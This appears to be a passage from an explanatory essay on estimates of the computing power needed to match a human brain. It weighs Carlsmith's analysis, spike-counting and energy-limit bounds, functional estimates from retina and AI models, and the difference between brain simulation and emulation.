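To test this directly, an experimenter could change the activity of individual neurons without changing the ten variables, and see whether the variables then develop as before. If they did, over a wide range of tasks and changes, a simulation could ignore the individual neurons. Lindsay points out that researchers can manipulate artificial networks in almost any way, but the experiment that would best test an idea is often infeasible in a real brain.

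## Published estimates: reading a brain simulation as a compute requirement

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from about 10^12 to more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Many of the higher estimates assume that a machine would need as much computing power as it takes to run a detailed model of neurons or molecules. But that figure alone doesn't establish whether the model would do what a brain does, or whether a program using fewer operations could do it too.

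### What the cost of a simulation can prove

Let C be the FLOP/s that a simulation uses, and let R be the smallest number of FLOP/s with which any program could perform the brain's tasks. If the simulation performs those tasks, then C is enough, so

R ≤ C

If the simulation doesn't perform them, C gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on R. It may lack one mechanism, which could take very little computation or more than everything else combined.

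Carlsmith calls the two possible errors "overkill" and "underkill". A simulation is overkill if it computes details that the tasks don't depend on, and underkill if it leaves out something they do depend on. It can be both. Suppose a simulation uses 10^21 FLOP/s, although 10^15 would be enough for everything it gets right, and it lacks a mechanism that the tasks depend on. If that mechanism takes another 10^14 FLOP/s, then 1.1 × 10^15 is enough for the tasks. If the mechanism can't be simplified and takes 10^22, the tasks require more compute than the simulation uses, even though nearly all of the compute it uses is unnecessary.

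No simulation of a whole mammalian brain has performed the brain's tasks, so the compute figures given earlier for running simulations don't prove that any amount of compute is enough to perform them. To conclude that the compute used by a simulation is enough, we have to assume that a model with that level of detail would work if its builders had the right connections and settings. To conclude that this much compute is required, we also have to assume that no smaller program could perform the same tasks.

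For a fruit fly's brain, the candidates for C can differ by a factor of about a million. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that emulating the brain takes 10^9 FLOP/s if we count only signals between neurons, and 1.2 × 10^15 if we include the computation inside them. The integrate-and-fire model that identified most of the neuron types that move a fly's proboscis needs about 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about six times the lower estimate. That test didn't cover flying or learning, which might need more.

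### Dividing by the overhead

Suppose a simulation of the brain works and uses 10^21 FLOP/s. How much computation the tasks need then depends on the overhead.

| Assumed overhead | FLOP/s needed for the tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^21 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 |
| 1 million | 10^15 |

Dividing a brain simulation's FLOP/s by the overhead of simulating a device we understand can't establish the minimum compute for the brain's tasks, because there is only one minimum and the result depends on which simulation we start from. Simulating a V100's transistors has an overhead of roughly 200,000. Dividing 10^21 FLOP/s by that overhead gives 5 × 10^15, which looks plausible because it is close to several published estimates. But the same division reduces the 10^17 FLOP/s of single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons to 5 × 10^11, and Carlsmith's tentative 10^24 for detailed neurons to 5 × 10^18.

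An overhead is the gap between two particular levels of one device. For the V100, these are its transistors and the arithmetic it delivers to a user. For a brain simulation, the modeller chooses the lower level, but nobody knows the upper one. The overhead we would need is C/R, which we can't calculate without already knowing R.

The result depends on which device's overhead is used. The resistor grid that multiplies and adds has an overhead of 1, the Moog filter about 90, and Thompson's evolved circuit about a trillion. Dividing 10^21 by these overheads gives 10^21, 10^19 and 10^9 FLOP/s.

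The best evidence for a particular reduction factor comes from the detailed rat neuron model, whose smallest surrogate takes about 8,000 times fewer operations. Dividing the simulation's compute by 8,000 is reasonable for that model, at least on the inputs tested and with synapses that don't change. The result is still the compute needed to imitate neurons, and performing the brain's tasks may take less.

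### Estimates that count spikes

Mechanistic estimates add up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The most common kind assigns a number of operations to each spike that arrives at a synapse and multiplies this by the number of arrivals per second. In Carlsmith's survey, these estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. They share one method and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates they assume, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right.

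In 1998, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17. Carlsmith considers 100 spikes per second much too high, partly because of Peter Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith's own range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second would reduce Bostrom's total to between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

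With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that firing rate means 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each arrival. One operation is enough to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, and 100 is more than enough for the 40 operations that Sarpeshkar assigns to the way a synapse's effect develops over about 20 milliseconds. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's estimates for learning and for deciding when neurons fire have about the same upper limit.

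If synapses also change in important ways between spikes, a program might have to update every synapse every millisecond. That would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one operation per update.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He gives an under 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. He also gives probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to match that performance with a program that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as in the brain.

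| FLOP/s needed | Probability | What could put the minimum in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Fewer spikes than expected, or less than one operation per spike |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | Simple neurons and about one operation per spike |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | More elaborate synapses, learning or firing decisions |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Dendrites or synapses that resist simplification |
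| Above 10^21 | 5% | Chemistry that is extremely hard to imitate with arithmetic |

Carlsmith's median for these programs is around 10^15. The minimum for all programs can only be the same or lower, since other programs may summarise groups of neurons or work in a different way. He calls the probabilities rough and says they were still shifting in the final stages of his work.

### How later authors use the numbers

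*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes Carlsmith's figures as 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s of computation "occurring in the human brain", a quantity he had explicitly declined to estimate. The wording matters for forecasts. A computer with 10^16 FLOP/s might still match the brain if 10^21 is only an amount that would be enough, but it seems to be 100,000 times too slow if the brain actually performs 10^21.

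*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a human benchmark for estimating how many digital minds could exist. The same computers could run 100 times as many minds if the benchmark were 10^13, and a hundredth as many if it were 10^17. Using the benchmark this way also assumes that the same compute would be enough for consciousness, because Carlsmith considered only the tasks a brain performs.

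*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 from the literature. It treats a "brain-equivalent" as a convenient unit, like horsepower, and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a human mind. It says there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does.

### Simple models or full biology as the default

Much of the disagreement among experts comes from where they place the burden of proof. In Carlsmith's interviews, some experts started with a simple model that had worked reasonably well and wanted a reason to add detail, while others wanted a reason to leave anything out of the full biology.

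Anthony Zador leans toward simpler models of the brain. He told Carlsmith that models don't need to include the details of how a synapse's conductance changes over time. He also said he doubts neuroscientists have missed major parts of the brain.

Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate *C. elegans*, takes the opposite approach. He told Carlsmith that nobody yet knows how much simplification is possible, and that people should therefore focus on the most conservative estimates of the compute needed.

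Larson's rule makes sense for someone who has to choose a computer before knowing which details matter, since a computer that is too powerful will still run the model. It is less suitable for predicting the minimum compute needed, which may be far lower. Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet on what it will find. A neuroscientist may be right to keep every detail in a model while betting that most of them will turn out not to matter. Larson also suggested testing this by successfully simulating a simple nervous system and then seeing how much can be removed.

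Dendrites are one of the main reasons for high estimates. Eric Jonas, one of the two researchers behind the 6502 experiment, told Carlsmith that a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as one that only adds up its inputs. Tim Dettmers, a machine learning researcher, included computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron in a 2015 estimate of 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is an average of about 11 million operations per millisecond for each of 10^11 neurons. The rat neuron has active dendrites, and its smallest surrogate needs 2,700 operations per millisecond. So Dettmers's figure looks too high as a minimum for cortical neurons, though neurons elsewhere may differ and the surrogate can't learn.

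Paul Thagard and Jack Tuszynski each reached about 10^21 by counting smaller parts. Thagard counted proteins, and Tuszynski counted states of microtubules, the hollow protein fibres that help give cells their shape. But as Carlsmith puts it, "you can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." Either figure would be a requirement only if the proteins or microtubules did computation that the brain's tasks depend on and that no shorter program could summarise.

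### Byrnes's argument and the replies

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, uses the overhead argument to support a low estimate. In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that 10^13 to 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, and he calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit for running a human-level AI. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

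One commenter replied that the card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse. To use the card's fast circuits, a program would have to represent the missing connections as zeros and process perhaps 10^15 connections 100 times per second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory. One card can fetch only about 10^12, so the program would need around 100 cards.

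The estimates of 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s may be compatible. This particular host does work multiplying by zero that a chip designed for sparse networks could avoid. Carlsmith's estimates leave such work out because he assumes that memory and communication are adequate. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that one gaming card could run a brain-like network, but a weak reason to think that the brain's tasks require 10^17 FLOP/s.

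Another commenter in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* calculated that updating 68 trillion connections 1,000 times per second would require about 7 × 10^16 operations per second. By the commenter's figures, 17 data-centre processors could do the arithmetic, but storing the connections would take nearly 1,000.

Byrnes answers that a program doesn't need a virtual neuron for each real one. About 100 neurons in the cortex form a closely connected group called a minicolumn, and a programmer might write code for the minicolumn's function directly. He compares synapses to the cells of a memory chip. If each cell has six transistors and the chip stores every bit in three cells to guard against errors, counting transistors overestimates the stored information by a factor of 18. He guesses that counting synapses overestimates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

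The memory chip example shows how a count of parts can be too high, but not whether the synapse count is too high. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody really knows what minicolumns do. In the same discussion, hold_my_fish suggests that extra capacity may be useful for computation even when the brain doesn't need it to store facts. If so, a smaller program might save memory but need more operations or learn less well.

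### A limit from the brain's energy use

The brain uses about 20 watts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, E is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

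Carlsmith converts this to FLOP/s under different assumptions about how many bits each operation erases. If each operation erases one bit, the limit is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^21. Current digital multipliers also discard intermediate results, so they erase around 500 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

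Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22. This limit is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

These numbers are limits on an ideal computer that runs on the brain's power. They are also limits on R only if everything useful the brain does takes at least as much energy as an ideal operation. Landauer's principle doesn't guarantee this, because a computer can in theory perform arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith finds it more persuasive that the brain's actual mechanisms use far more than the minimum energy. For instance, a single cortical spike releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. If each necessary operation used at least one molecule of ATP, which supplies energy to cells, the limit would be about 10^20 FLOP/s.

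We can test how informative this kind of limit is by applying it to a computer. *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes graphics processors that use about 100 watts and perform about 10^11 FLOP/s. At one bit per operation and the same temperature, their limit would be 3 × 10^22 operations per second, about 300 billion times their actual speed. The brain could be just as far below its own limit.

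Even so, the limit helps identify overhead in the most detailed simulations. If R is at most 7 × 10^21, a real-time simulation of the brain's metabolism at 10^25 FLOP/s has an overhead of at least 1,400, and a simulation of every molecule at 10^43 FLOP/s has an overhead of at least 10^21. A simulation of ion channels at 10^21 FLOP/s is within the limit, so we can't use the limit to determine whether it is more detailed than necessary.

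Estimating the compute requirement from the electricity that existing computers use is less helpful, because the result depends on how efficient the chips are. Sandberg considers an estimate by Krauss that corresponds to 10 terawatts of computing for one brain. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, roughly the average for computers at the time, this is 4 × 10^20 operations per second. Assuming more efficient graphics processors raises the figure 25-fold, to 10^22, for the same brain.

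### Estimates from programs that do part of the job

Functional estimates start with an artificial system that already does something a part of the brain does, and scale up its computation to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that begins processing what we see. In 1988 he estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the brain.

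Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain because the brain is 1,000 to a million times larger, depending on whether we compare mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it adapts to changes in light and can signal that an expected stimulus is missing.

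More recent neural networks predict the activity of cells in the retina. Carlsmith estimates that covering the whole retina with such networks would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. His estimate for the retina is at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Moravec's program leaves out some of the retina's functions, and Carlsmith suspects that the networks do far more arithmetic than they need to. The surrogates for the rat neuron support his suspicion, since the first used thousands of times more operations than a later one.

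Carlsmith also based estimates on EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise them. He then had to guess how much larger the network would need to be to match people's reliability, and what share of the visual cortex is used to recognise images.

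| Increase in network size | Share of visual areas doing the same job | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% of the visual cortex | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 100 times | 1% of the visual cortex | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1,000 times | 1% of the primary visual cortex | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The guesses account for most of the difference between the rows, and Carlsmith calls them "very made-up". He takes the results as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s isn't far too low. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared deep learning systems for images, speech and translation with parts of the brain and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain's capacity.

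We can directly calculate the compute needed to run a language model. Suppose a model uses 49 billion parameters to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes about one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 10^11 operations. At 50 tokens per second, the model needs 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, not counting the extra operations that relate each token to earlier ones in a long text. If it must generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning in ten seconds before answering, it needs 10^14 FLOP/s.

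This is stronger evidence than the compute used by a brain simulation, because anyone can check whether the model does the task. If it translates letters as well as a professional translator, 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is enough for translating letters, whatever the translator's neurons are doing. The result doesn't extend to tasks the model does badly or can't attempt, such as controlling a hand. We also can't scale the figure up to the whole brain, because we don't know what fraction of the brain's computation goes into translating a letter. The figure excludes training, which usually takes far more compute than running the model on any single task.

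Carlsmith thinks the most relevant number for predicting when AI will match people is how much compute the first successful systems will use. Their designers may find a program that needs far more compute than the minimum, or one that needs much less than any model of neurons. Functional estimates are the most directly relevant to this number.

### Copying a particular brain

A machine that only has to match the brain's performance can use any method, but a copy of a particular person's brain also has to preserve that person's memories and habits. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that only reproduces a system's outputs, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's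 style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

Details that are overhead for one aim can therefore be essential for the other. A program that translates letters doesn't need to include the strength of any synapse in a translator's brain, but a copy of the translator might need most of them. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse. At 4.7 bits each, storing the strengths of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take about 60 to 600 terabytes. The copy's synapses may also have to change so that it can learn as the original did.

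A copy of a person may not need every ion channel. Fitting a separate surrogate to each neuron might preserve what makes the person distinctive, if the surrogates also reproduced how the neurons learn. Ray Kurzweil scaled up programs that do the work of small brain regions and estimated that matching the whole brain's function would take 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second. He allowed up to 10^19 for simulating a particular personality. The higher figure includes 1,000 calculations for each spike that reaches a synapse, to cover interactions in the dendrites.

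Even if the program must work the way the brain does, that doesn't determine a single compute requirement. Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that every state of the program should have to correspond to a state of the brain, and every step to a change in the brain. This would exclude a program that divides its work between two halves, as the brain does, but uses methods completely unlike the brain's within each half. Carlsmith worries that the result would depend on which operations count as basic, since basic operations wouldn't have to correspond to anything in the brain.

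Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. For mice, they estimate 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, using models that range from point neurons to neurons with five compartments. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 3 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The 500-compartment neurons counted earlier would take thousands of times more. The most demanding level on their scale also requires a time resolution of microseconds or finer, and 4 million FLOP/s would allow only four operations per neuron per microsecond.
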